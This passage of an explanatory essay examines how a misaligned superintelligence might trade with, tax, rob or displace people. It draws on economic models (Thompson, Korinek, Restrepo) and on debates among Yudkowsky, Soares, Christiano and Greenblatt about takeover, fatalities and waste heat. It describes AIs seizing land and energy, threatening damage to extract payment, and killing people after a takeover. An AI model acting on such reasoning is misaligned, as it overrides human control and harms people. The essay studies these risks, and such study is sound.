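Thompson also lets this AI choose only between stealing, buying and ignoring, so it can't force people to work. Refusing to produce is a good defence against theft, but a much weaker one against forced labour. A bandit who finds an empty barn can threaten to burn down the farmhouse unless the farmer fills it, and a superintelligence could presumably make threats at least as frightening.

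The defence also applies only to things that people have yet to make. An AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, but it could take the ore, the land above it and the sunlight that falls there, because these already exist.

### What if the AI doesn't need people's work?

In Thompson's models, the AI doesn't take everything people have only because it wants what they will produce later. He argues that it might want the zinc people make, for example, even if it were better at making zinc than they are. People would have a comparative advantage in such work because the AI could use its computing power for harder problems.

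*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives bees and humans as an example of two species that benefit each other although one is vastly more powerful. A beekeeper leaves a hive enough honey for the winter because the bees will make more next summer. Thompson's ruler treats people the same way. But the bees also need a meadow, and if the beekeeper could earn more by building houses on it, she would no longer have a financial reason to keep them.

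People have sometimes paid others for what they needed and sometimes taken it. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares a misaligned superintelligence to the European states that divided Africa among themselves and extracted its labour and resources. A coloniser who wants labour has some reason to keep the workers alive, but one who wants only a village's land may drive the villagers away.

Thompson's formula doesn't cover the second possibility. After a seizure, his AI gets only s, the little that impoverished people still produce. But it would also have their land and energy, and it could use these itself. Let r be what it could make with them each period. If we put r in place of s, the AI taxes people only when

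γ ≥ (S − T)/(S − r).

With S = 100 and T = 30 as before, the threshold rises quickly as r approaches what the AI gets from taxing:

| What the AI makes itself each period (r) | Discount factor needed for it to tax people |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 0.74 |
| 20 | about 0.88 |
| 25 | about 0.93 |
| 29 | about 0.99 |
| 30 or more | no discount factor below 1 is high enough |

With r = 40, the formula gives 70/60, or about 1.17, and no discount factor can be that high. Seizing everything gets the AI 100 now instead of 30, and 40 in every later period instead of 30, so it seizes everything however patient it is.

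Patience makes seizure more attractive to the AI in this case. With r = 40 and a discount factor of 0.9, the AI gains 160 more from seizing than from taxing. With a discount factor of 0.99, it gains 1,060 more. People could still protect themselves if they could make the AI lose more from a seizure than it would gain, for instance by threatening to destroy its data centres. But a more patient AI would accept greater losses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach the same general conclusion from their own model, which predicts that an agent will trade only as long as it gains more from trade than from force.

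Thompson concludes that an AI would rob people of everything only if they can't punish it, they can't flee from it, and it is impatient. But if r is at least as large as T, an AI that people can neither punish nor flee from would do so even if it were very patient. Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) calls an earlier version of the paper a welcome contribution to a literature, not the final word. That is a sensible reading, because the paper's optimism depends heavily on what people's work is worth.

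### How the choice would change over time

r depends on how much the AI still relies on people. While people run the factories, r is low. If the AI drove the workers out of a chip factory, it would be left with machines that nobody could operate. The AI also has the most to fear from punishment at this stage, so it has good reasons to pay.

Once robots can build other robots, r rises more for some people than for others. Suppose the AI still needs human engineers to run its chip factories. An engineer who lives in a small flat produces a great deal and takes up hardly any land. The rancher produces $50,000 a year on land that the AI could cover with solar panels. A powerful AI that compared what each of them produced with what it could make from their land would keep the engineer and evict the rancher. It might also move people into smaller homes and take the freed land, instead of choosing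 between taxing everyone and robbing everyone.

When the AI controls its whole supply chain, r probably exceeds T almost everywhere. The AI can tax only what a person produces beyond what they need to live on. A robot on the same land could do the same work without a house or a field of wheat. The AI would keep people working only if they could do something its machines couldn't, or do it with fewer resources. A superintelligence might find a few such tasks, but perhaps not enough for eight billion people.

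Thompson's payoffs never change, but an AI could change its policy when its circumstances changed. It could pay people while they could punish it, tax them while it needed their work, and take their land when it no longer did. Each choice would be the best one for it at the time, even if its goal never changed. After twenty years of honest trade with an AI, people would still know very little about what it would do once robots could replace them. A better warning sign would be how much of the AI's supply chain still depended on people.

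### Paying an AI to do less damage

An AI that could supply itself might still hurt people, even if it left them alone. Suppose the Riemann AI has its own land and power stations, and releases hot water into a river because this is the cheapest way to cool its chips. It doesn't want the fish, but the heat kills them, and a town downstream makes its living by catching them. Thompson suggests that people might pay such an AI to do less damage, an idea he takes from the economist Ronald Coase.

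Suppose proper cooling towers would cost the AI 10 units a year, and the hot water costs the town 50. If the town pays the AI 30 units a year for the towers, each is 20 better off. Any price between 10 and 50 would help both. Thompson adds that the more damage an AI does, the more reason people have to find a way to pay it.

They also need the means to pay, which severe damage can destroy. A town that has already lost its fish may be able to raise only 5 units a year, so there is no deal, even though the river is worth 50 to it.

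Both sides would also have to keep the agreement. Thompson accepts that the idea works only if the terms are cheap enough to define and enforce. The town could enforce them without a court by paying monthly and stopping if the water got warm. But if the AI learned that people would pay it to stop doing damage, it might threaten new damage to get paid again. As long as a government could still punish the AI, the town wouldn't need to pay at all, because the law could require the cooling towers.

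The hardest part of trading with an AI might be finding something to offer it. If several AIs divided the industry among themselves and still used money, people with savings could pay them in the same currency. A single AI that controlled everything it used would not need money.

People would then have to offer the AI something it valued and couldn't make or take more easily itself. They could promise not to sabotage its power lines, but the promise would matter only if they could reach the lines. They could offer land, but an AI strong enough to ignore their laws could take it. They could also offer future work, which the AI can't seize because nobody has done it yet. A mathematician in the town might offer the Riemann AI her next ten years of ideas in exchange for a clean river. It would probably accept if her ideas brought the proof closer, but an AI far better at mathematics than any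 human might have no use for them.

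## If it pays, could people still afford to live?

Even if the Riemann AI obeys every law and pays the market price for all its land and electricity, it could drive up the cost of food and housing until some people couldn't afford them. The effect on people would depend mostly on who owns the land, energy and machines. Owners could get very rich by selling or renting to the AI, while people who live on their wages might not earn enough to survive.

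### People and machines as competitors

In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018), the economist Anton Korinek treats people and machines alike, though economists usually treat people as agents who want things and machines as objects that people use. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School of Business. Both also supply work, and both multiply if they get more resources than they need to maintain themselves.

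A machine can fit this description without wanting anything. If a server brings in more money than it costs to run and replace, somebody will probably buy another one, and the number of servers will grow. Korinek's title refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that human populations grow until the land can barely feed them.

In Korinek's simplest example, the economy produces

Y = Tᵅ × (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)¹⁻ᵅ.

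T is a fixed amount of land or energy. Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of people and machines, and Aₕ and Aₘ are the amounts of work each person and each machine does. Landowners receive the fraction α of everything the economy makes. Machines can do any work that people do, so only the total amount of work matters.

Machines multiply until one more of them would earn only its upkeep, sₘ. A unit of work sells for the same price whoever does it, so the human wage ends up at

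w = sₘ × Aₕ/Aₘ.

Suppose a person and a machine each do one unit of work a year, the machine's upkeep is 10 a year, and the person needs 5 a year to live. The wage is 10, twice what the person needs. If better machines do ten units of work for the same upkeep, the wage falls to 1, which is below subsistence, the least income a person can live on.

But the landowners' income grows with the economy. Korinek shows that productive machines could let the land support more people than it would without machines, as long as people receive all the land rent. The machines would then get only their upkeep, and Korinek adds that one could even think of them as legally free but with no money to spare.

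At the other extreme, the machines get the rent and the economy runs without people. Its solar plants, chip factories and robot makers can sell to one another. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) concludes that an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines" is possible. AIs could bring this about legally if they started with some property and then saved more than people do, as the Riemann AI could because it would spend nothing on things like holidays.

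Korinek proves that if machines keep getting more productive, human wages and the human population both shrink towards zero, with three exceptions. People survive if they own everything, including the machines. They also survive if AIs have no use for the land and energy that go into making what people consume, or if AIs need something that only human workers can help make.

The decline could come after some good years. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* (2017), Korinek and Stiglitz expect AIs to compete at first for things that matter little to people, such as silicon, so that humanity as a whole gains from trading with them. They expect fierce competition for land and energy to come later. Even then, people might not starve. Korinek and Stiglitz think it would be enough for the decline if more and more couples decided they couldn't afford the space and education they wanted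 for their children.

### The tenant and the landlord

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen without theft. A plot of land grows enough food for one person. A worker earns 8 a year and rents the plot for 5, because 5 is the most a machine could earn there. He has 3 left for everything else.

Then AI improves until it can earn 50 a year on the same plot. The AI offers the landlord 50, and the worker can't match it. He can't afford to buy his food from a farmer either, because the farmer also has to pay 50 for each plot and raises prices to cover it. So the worker can't afford to eat, even though the AI pays its rent in full, the landlord's income has risen tenfold, and the economy produces more than before.

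Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, points out that relative prices can't all fall, in response to people in Silicon Valley who expect AI to make everything cheaper. Computers and robots may get cheaper compared with food, housing and energy, but those then become more expensive compared with computers and robots. If human work also gets cheaper compared with food, a worker has to work longer for each meal, even if gadgets are cheap.

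Better farming might save him. If the AI also invents a way for one plot to feed ten people, each of them has to cover only a tenth of the rent, which is 5 again. With a rent of 50 and a wage of 8, the plot has to feed at least seven people. So tenants can survive if farming improves about as fast as rents rise. High land prices do encourage people to use less land, as in Korinek's example of skyscrapers. But Korinek and Stiglitz point out that human biology changes slowly while machines improve exponentially. Inventors can keep reducing the electricity a calculation takes, but they can't do much about how many calories a person needs.

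Someone who owns exactly one plot can keep eating from it however high the rent goes. If she leases it to the AI for 50 and farming hasn't improved, she has to pay about 50 for food grown elsewhere, so she gains almost nothing. Only people with more land than they need to live on get rich.

She could also lose her safety by selling too early. If interest rates are 5% and buyers don't foresee the rise in rents, a plot that earns 5 a year sells for about 100. If she puts the 100 in a bank, she gets 5 a year in interest while the rent on her old plot climbs to 50, and she is soon in the same position as the tenant. She would do better to buy shares in companies that grow as fast as rents.

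### Would wages keep up?

The tenant would be fine if his wage rose as fast as the rent. *We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), gives a fairly hopeful account of wages. He assumes that AI can do any kind of work given enough compute, and that compute grows without limit. AI then does at least part of every kind of work the economy needs to keep growing, such as producing energy and food. People may still have some other jobs to themselves, perhaps in crafts or hospitality.

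Compute is never free in this model, because it always has other uses. An employer will therefore pay a worker as much as it would cost to replace her with compute, but no more. If replacing an engineer takes $200 of compute a day, she can earn $200 a day. Restrepo finds that average wages end up higher than they were before AI could do everything. This makes sense if workers who got a bad deal from the AI economy could leave it and produce things for one another.

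But the tenant can't leave, because he would need land to grow his food. Restrepo's model has no fixed supply of land, so we can't use it to work out whether wages would keep up with rents. Korinek and Stiglitz note that workers can be worse off even if their wages buy as many manufactured goods as before, because they also have to pay for housing.

The two accounts also make different assumptions about machines. Korinek assumes that machines keep getting more productive, so wages in his account shrink towards zero. Restrepo assumes that the amount of compute needed to replace a worker eventually stops falling. If it kept halving while the price of compute stayed the same, the worker's wage would keep halving too.

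Both expect workers to get a shrinking share of total income. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that the world's computers could together perform about 10²¹. Using the higher figure, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁷. Suppose that computers one day perform 10³⁰, and that replacing a worker takes as much computation as one brain performs. Workers' share of income would then be at most

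8 × 10²⁷ ÷ (10³⁰ + 8 × 10²⁷) ≈ 0.8%.

According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), workers' share in the United States was 58.4% in 2019, down from 67.8% in 1987.

A small share of a huge economy can still be a good income. If output grows a hundredfold while workers' share falls from 58.4% to 0.8%, workers earn about 37% more in total. If output grows only fiftyfold, they earn about a third less. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labour income can survive even as the last tasks that only people can do disappear, but only under some conditions.

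The order of events matters as well. Korinek describes four scenarios from his work with the economist Donghyun Suh:

| Work that only people do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Some always remains, and automation is gradual | They rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| None remains after 20 years | They rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete |
| None remains after 5 years | They start to collapse in year 3 |
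| Some always remains, but a burst of automation comes first | They collapse, then recover as capital accumulates |

In the 20-year scenario, wages collapse and the economy then grows by 18% a year. So rising wages early in automation wouldn't be good evidence that workers were safe. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that more automation would raise average wages today, but would also reduce workers' share of income and could lower wages in some industries. Even if that's true, it's weak evidence about an economy in which machines can do everything.

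Workers would be much safer if machines could never do some essential job. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if even one essential physical task stays beyond machines, workers can keep a fixed share of output however much compute there is. If that share were 10%, a tenfold increase in output would also raise their income tenfold. The exact result depends on a particular formula for how physical and mental work combine, and on robots never learning the task. Binder's calculations assume instead that robots and AI can do all the work.

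Some jobs might stay human because customers want a person to do them. Korinek mentions therapists, childcare workers, athletes and clergy. Restrepo is more sceptical, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Even if these jobs stay human, the Riemann AI won't pay to watch football, so the footballer needs fans with money. Fans who can't earn money by working must get it from property or from the state. The landlord who collects 50 from the AI can afford tickets, and the footballer can pay his rent if enough landlords buy them.

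### What comparative advantage promises

Some people aren't worried about wages, because the theory of comparative advantage implies that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Thompson used this theory to argue that a powerful AI might want what people produce. Stuart Armstrong tests the theory's limits with an example in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video.

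The person makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers. Both are better off because each uses half the energy they would have needed without the trade. She uses 10,000 joules to make the video, instead of 20,000 to make the hamburgers herself. The AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers, instead of 20 to make the video.

But the AI could have made 500 videos with the person's 10,000 joules. Armstrong concludes that the AI would much rather have her energy than her video, and that comparative advantage protects people only if something else already stops the AI from robbing them.

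An AI that obeys the law could offer to buy the energy from its owner. It can make 2,000 hamburgers with 10,000 joules, so it would gain by paying her anything less than that. If several AIs bid against one another, she should get close to 2,000 hamburgers, far more than the two she would get for a video made with the same energy. A person who owns no energy has to buy it at the same price. He would pay nearly 2,000 hamburgers for 10,000 joules and make a video worth two, so he couldn't earn a living at the price that makes her rich.

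None of this contradicts the theory, which implies that people who trade freely do at least as well as they would by not trading, but not that they can live on what they get. When an interviewer raised comparative advantage in *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI* (Pethokoukis, 2022), Korinek said that people could still work after AI had learned to do everything, but their wages might be too low to live on.

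In 2024, Korinek compared human workers to horses. Horses still have a comparative advantage over people in some kinds of work, but the combustion engine has greatly reduced what that work is worth. Like the beekeeper's bees, a horse needs land that its owner could put to better use, but people can own the land themselves.

The promise is also worth less to someone who owns nothing. A family with its own farm can grow its food and get by without trading with the AI. But a tenant is worse off even if he never trades with the AI, because it is bidding for the land he lives on.

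### Could people and AIs keep separate economies?

Perhaps people could trade with one another and let the AIs trade among themselves. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which this happens. It has two powerful AIs and two humans. In equilibrium the humans buy nothing from the AIs, even though every buyer gets more benefit per dollar from either AI than from either human.

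This happens because the AIs never buy from humans, since they get more for each dollar by buying from each other or from themselves. A dollar that a human spends on an AI's products therefore never comes back, and a human who keeps spending this way eventually has no money and gets no benefit from anything. Humans do better by buying only from themselves and each other, so the superintelligent AIs are useless to them.

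In another version of the model, two parties trade only if each gets at least twice as much benefit per dollar from the other's products as from its own. Suppose you get 3 units of benefit from a dollar spent on your own products and 5 from a dollar spent on mine. If we each spend everything on the other's products, we each end up with half of the money, and you get 2.5 units for every dollar in the economy. If you instead spend only on your own products while I keep buying from you, you end up with all the money and get 3. So you would stop buying from me, even though my products give you more per dollar, unless you got at least 6 units from a dollar spent on them.

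One weakness of the model, though, is that it fixes how much benefit each dollar buys, so human products can never get cheaper. In a real market, people running out of dollars would cut their prices, perhaps until the AIs found something worth buying. Trade would then resume, but the prices might again be too low for people to live on.

The model also leaves out land and other shared resources. If people and AIs need the same land, separation would be hard to maintain. The AI and the tenant in the land example don't trade with each other, but the AI wants the land he rents, and he can be evicted if his landlord alone agrees to let the AI have it.

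Two separate economies could work if AIs had no use for the land people live on. This is one of Korinek's exceptions, and it might hold if AIs built mostly in deserts, at sea or in space. It is less plausible if a solar industry grows quickly on Earth, because by Binder's figures it would reach the limits of the planet's land after eight or nine doublings.

People could also separate the human and AI economies by law. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest a human "reservation", in which people would keep some of the scarce land and energy and the law would limit their right to sell it to AIs. They could then go on using it no matter how high its price rose. Energy gets used up, so people would need permanent rights to a certain amount each year.

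Korinek and Stiglitz give two reasons why people would be tempted to sell land to AIs: they may be less patient than AIs, and AIs may offer more than any human buyer would. Sales that both sides want could also hurt other people. If a family sells its farm, it may be well off, but less land is left for growing food, and everyone who buys food pays more. Banning such sales could prevent this, but it would also stop the family from getting rich. A country could instead let people lease out land above a certain amount, so that they could profit from high rents without giving up the land they depend on.

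### Owning a share

People who own part of the automated economy can prosper without working. Korinek suggests in slides from 2021 that the gains might go in the short run to owners of existing capital and to workers with skills that are still scarce. In the long run, Korinek expects them to go to owners of land and energy, because nobody can make more of these. A pension fund with shares in power companies could protect its members better than a pay rise would.

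Ownership protects people only if the income reaches them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which AI can make either goods for people or copies of itself. A few "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than the others, and nobody can reliably tell them from machines that work properly. The mutants spread until AIs produce only more AIs, and human consumption falls to zero. This can happen without the machines seizing anything or wanting to multiply, because those that make more copies become more common. Shareholders would therefore also need to know whether their company's machines were working for them.

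Many people own little or no land or shares. Korinek told Pethokoukis that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, is one answer, and spreading the ownership of capital more widely is another. A government could pay for either by taxing land rents. Taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of land, whereas a heavy tax on robots may lead companies to build fewer of them. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that as long as governments can tax such rents, AI that replaces workers could leave everyone better off.

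The tax might not have to be high. Suppose a country has 1,000 plots like the tenant's, each renting for 50, and 100 workers without land who earn 8 each. Each worker needs another 42 to rent a plot, which comes to 4,200 in total, or 8.4% of all rents. Korinek similarly thinks a "small sliver" of the extra output would be enough to compensate workers.

With 1,000 such workers, however, the tax would have to be 84%, and they would need every plot in the country. A low tax is enough when people need only a small part of what the AIs are bidding for. The payment must also rise with rents, because a worker who gets a fixed 42 a year can't keep his plot once the rent reaches 60. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest adjusting people's income regularly to keep pace with land and energy prices.

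Governments usually collect and spend taxes within their own borders, which is a serious problem for poor countries. Korinek told Pethokoukis that the Global South is more vulnerable than rich countries because its comparative advantage is in labour. If AI replaces a country's garment workers and call-centre staff, its government may have few data centres to tax. The tax revenue would go to countries with no legal duty to those workers, and Korinek could only hope that people in rich countries would find a way to share the gains.

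### Would governments still serve people?

Redistribution requires a government willing to tax some of the world's richest owners, year after year, to support people whose work it no longer needs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that this willingness could fade. Companies and states serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work and brings in the revenue, companies and states lose much of their reason to serve people, even if no AI is trying to take over.

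Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome. People keep a lot of wealth through shares or a basic income, and may live as well as they do now. But AI systems control a growing share of resources and make more of the decisions, so businesses pay less attention to what people want, even though growth figures are excellent. Eventually, almost all economic activity might go into building computers for calculations that no human understands or cares about. In the Riemann AI's economy, people could likewise be well fed while most of the world's electricity goes into one proof.

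Kulveit and colleagues regard this outcome as an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct most resources to their own ends. It would also be fragile, because people would be living on payments they couldn't enforce, and whoever made those payments could decide to stop.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the tokens that AI systems process, compares this future to countries that depend on oil revenue. A government that gets most of its money from oil depends less on its citizens' work, and so has less reason to look after them. The paper claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is badly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on public jobs and services. But ordinary Saudis and Omanis have little say in how they are governed. Oil states therefore suggest that people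 may live quite well on income that they don't work for, though at the discretion of their rulers.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises the whole argument in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026). He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition, as each loss of influence leads to the next. People who saw their wages and political power shrinking would probably organise, strike, vote for different governments or refuse to use the technology. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause social upheaval before the AI arrives.

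He is surely right that people would resist, but resistance doesn't always succeed. Strikes would achieve little once robots ran the factories, and many people may see no reason to protest while their wages are still rising. *Position* therefore argues that governments should pass the tax before they lose their incentive to help people.

The law might last, because people may not need to be economically useful to have political influence. Retired people don't work, yet governments in many democracies pay them generous pensions, partly because they vote. But today's pensioners have working children who expect pensions too, and governments still need human police officers and soldiers. If AI replaced the police and the army as well, a government that wanted to ignore an election would need far fewer people to cooperate.

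## Would a very rich AI leave people enough?

If people lost their political influence and nobody needed their work, they might still survive because the AI had so much that it didn't miss what they used. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as reaches the Earth, so an AI that could use the whole solar system might leave the Earth alone because it would lose so little by doing so. People would depend on the AI having plenty to spare only if nobody could punish it and it wanted nothing they made. As long as laws bind the AI, they can require it to leave people enough.

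### Seventy-seven dollars

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects this hope in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He supposes that a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, and asks what it would lose by leaving a gap for the Earth. The Earth catches the light that falls on a disc of area πR², out of a sphere of area 4πd², where R is its radius and d its distance from the Sun. In metres, that gives

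πR² ÷ 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same fraction of $170 billion, Yudkowsky's figure for the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, is about $77. But Arnault won't send you $77 just because he would hardly notice the loss.

Suppose the Riemann AI needs the Sun's entire output for a thousand years to find its proof. Letting the Earth keep its sunlight would delay the proof by about 14 seconds. If the AI has no concern at all for people, it has no reason to accept that delay.

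The comparison with Arnault is a little unfair. Giving $77 to each of eight billion people would cost him more than $600 billion, so he has to refuse almost everyone, however generous he is. The AI would get only one such request from humanity, and it would be to keep something people already had. Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault might give money away or spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to". He argues that Arnault's choice depends almost entirely on what Arnault wants, and very little on how rich he is.

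An AI that wanted people to live could keep them alive with a small share of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or roughly five millionths of that sunlight. Growing their food would take hundreds of times more light, because crops turn little of it into food, but still well under 1% of the total.

An AI with a bounded goal might stop long before it had surrounded the Sun. Yudkowsky replies that if a company like OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. A modest AI therefore protects people only if it can restrain greedier ones built later.

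### How little concern would be enough?

Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, makes a similar case in *But why would the AI kill us?*, arguing that an AI wholly indifferent to people would kill them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that total indifference is a lot to assume. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Even a very slight wish to keep people alive could outweigh that gain.

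A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that most societies would spend far more than that on things like protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to form in a similarly messy way. People would also stand out among the things it might care about, because they built it and it would have dealt with them from the start.

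In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the outcome depends on whether an agent cares more about people than about what it could do with their resources. Christiano argues that those resources may be worth almost nothing to a very rich AI. So he can accept Yudkowsky's argument about an indifferent AI and still expect many misaligned AIs to leave people alive.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. He thinks it about 85% likely that they have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 20% likely that a small motive isn't enough. Together, these estimates give roughly a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that such a motive exists and is enough. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, which would help in some of the remaining cases.

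Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die after such a takeover, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. The AIs' industrial growth accounts for 15 of those 25 percentage points. The rest comes mainly from AIs that kill people to win or keep power, or that actively want to harm or alter them. A slight concern for people would do little against those dangers, because in those cases killing people might gain an AI much more than a billionth of its resources.

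These numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. In an earlier comment on Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and later lowered this to perhaps 20%. Christiano puts the chance of billions of deaths at about 50%. One reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Nobody has observed a takeover, so the estimates mostly reflect how these writers imagine an AI's preferences.

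Soares thinks that making a superintelligence care about people even slightly is almost as hard as making it fully share human values. It might also care about something that only resembles people. He compares this to humans who decide to preserve nature but then redesign it to suit their tastes, for example by removing the suffering of wild animals. An AI could similarly replace people with beings it liked better.

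An AI that really cared about people might still not preserve the world they live in. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a very small motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. Or it might scan their brains and run them as computer programs, which he thinks could take about a trillionth of its resources. He estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth, so an AI that cared slightly more might do that instead. But an AI that cared only about how many people were alive would have no reason to use the extra resources.

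An AI might spare people because it expects to meet aliens who would pay for living humans, or because it suspects it is in a simulation that tests how it treats its makers. Christiano thinks such arguments matter when sparing people costs very little. Soares accepts that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he doesn't count this as leaving people alone. These arguments depend on beings we know nothing about, so they are a poor basis for confidence that an AI would spare people.

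If an AI would gain only a billionth of its resources by killing people, a slight wish to keep them alive could be enough to save them. But another slight preference, such as wanting to turn the Earth into a giant data centre, could outweigh that wish and lead the AI to kill them. Christiano lists this among the ways people might die. His argument shows that an AI's weak preferences could matter enormously, but we can't yet predict them.

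The AI might also see people as a threat. Soares argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival, and that killing them might be easier than watching them forever. The researcher Carl Shulman replied in the same discussion that even several superintelligent guards per person would use few resources compared with what people's bodies already use. That seems right for an AI with the whole solar system, but an AI that had only just won control might not have guards to spare.

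### The price of a month

An AI would start by building on Earth, where people live, and wouldn't surround the Sun with collectors until late in its growth. Sunlight is therefore a poor measure of what it would give up by sparing people. Christiano thinks pollution from fast industrial growth is a more important and more plausible danger than the collectors. To keep the Earth livable, the AI would have to build more slowly or move its factories off Earth sooner.

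Christiano guesses that this would delay the AI by something like a month rather than a year. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be under a month, and very likely under a year. A patient AI would lose almost nothing by waiting that long. The universe's expansion gradually carries distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that starts later can settle fewer of them. If the AI lost everything it could reach at a steady rate over ten billion years, a month's delay would put one part in 120 billion out of reach.

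An impatient AI would lose much more by waiting. If its yearly discount factor is 0.9, a month's delay reduces the value of everything it hopes to gain by about 0.9%. That is about a billion times the patient AI's loss, and a slight concern for people might not be enough to make the AI tolerate it. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI is less likely to attempt a takeover and more likely to accept a deal with people, so this danger may be less common than it seems.

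Competition could also make a month's delay dangerous for an AI. Suppose two AIs start with equal industry that doubles every month, and one waits a month to protect people. Its rival then has twice as much industry, or two thirds of their combined total. Together the AIs lose almost nothing in the long run, but the one that waited might lose a war. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

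Two AIs with a slight concern for people could avoid this by agreeing to wait together. They would need to be able to check on each other, as countries do when they agree to limit their weapons. Soares doubts there would be a long contest, because he expects one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly. If he is right, the winner could easily wait, but it would do so only if it had some reason to.

An AI might also care slightly about people and still never act on it. People often neglect minor wishes they could easily satisfy, because even an easy task takes some attention. Greenblatt thinks this is possible but unlikely for an AI that was already planning an enormous expansion. The AI would also have to consider protecting people early in its plans, since deciding to do so a year later wouldn't help those who had already died.

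### Waste heat on Earth

Heat is one reason fast growth on Earth could kill people. Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, which the planet can get rid of only by radiating it into space. The Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, according to *Welfare Biology and AI* (Drescher, 2026), a forum analysis of what superintelligence might do to life on Earth. It reflects about 30% of this and absorbs the rest, about 120,000 terawatts. People use about 18 terawatts.

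The calculation that follows is a rough one, not a published forecast. Six doublings would multiply energy use by 64:

20 terawatts × 2⁶ = 1,280 terawatts,

which is about 1% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. On the earlier timetable for an automated economy, in which energy use soon doubles every year, this would take about ten years.

Drescher calculates that adding heat equal to 1% of incoming sunlight would warm the Earth by about 0.7°C, not counting changes that amplify warming, such as extra water vapour in the air and darker ground where ice has melted. Spread over the planet's surface, 1,280 terawatts of waste heat is about 2.5 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds a little under 4 watts per square metre and would eventually warm the Earth by around 3°C. In proportion, the waste heat would eventually cause about 2°C of warming, on top of what greenhouse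 gases have already caused.

| Doublings of energy use | Energy use (terawatts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.02% | about 0.03°C |
| 6 | 1,280 | 1% | about 2°C |
| 7 | 2,560 | 2% | about 4°C |
| 8 | 5,120 | 4% | about 8°C |

The last row is the least reliable, because the climate may not respond in proportion to so much heat. But people would have little time to react, since an economy that doubled every year would go from causing 2°C of eventual warming to causing about 8°C in two years. The oceans take decades to warm fully, so people would at first feel only part of the damage. Waste heat would at least stop when the machines did, unlike carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries.

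How much an economy heats the planet also depends on where its energy comes from. The table is for energy that adds new heat to the Earth's surface, such as nuclear power or electricity beamed down from satellites. A solar panel in a desert mostly uses light that the sand would have turned into heat anyway, so it adds heat only because it reflects less light than the sand did. An economy that ran on solar panels could therefore grow larger before it overheated the planet, but it would need a great deal of people's land.

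Slower growth only postpones the problem. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) use simple models of Earth-like planets whose inhabitants use more energy each year. They find that if energy use grows by about 1% a year, the planet may become uninhabitable within about a thousand years, whether the energy comes from its star or from fuels on the planet. Energy use would double about 14 times in that period, and by the automated timetable those doublings would take 18 years.

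An AI that paid for all its land and fuel could still make the planet too hot for farming, because nobody sells the right to heat the Earth. A government with power over the AI could tax or cap its waste heat. Without such a rule, the AI would slow down only when the heat became a problem for its own machines, and computer chips can run at temperatures that would kill a person.

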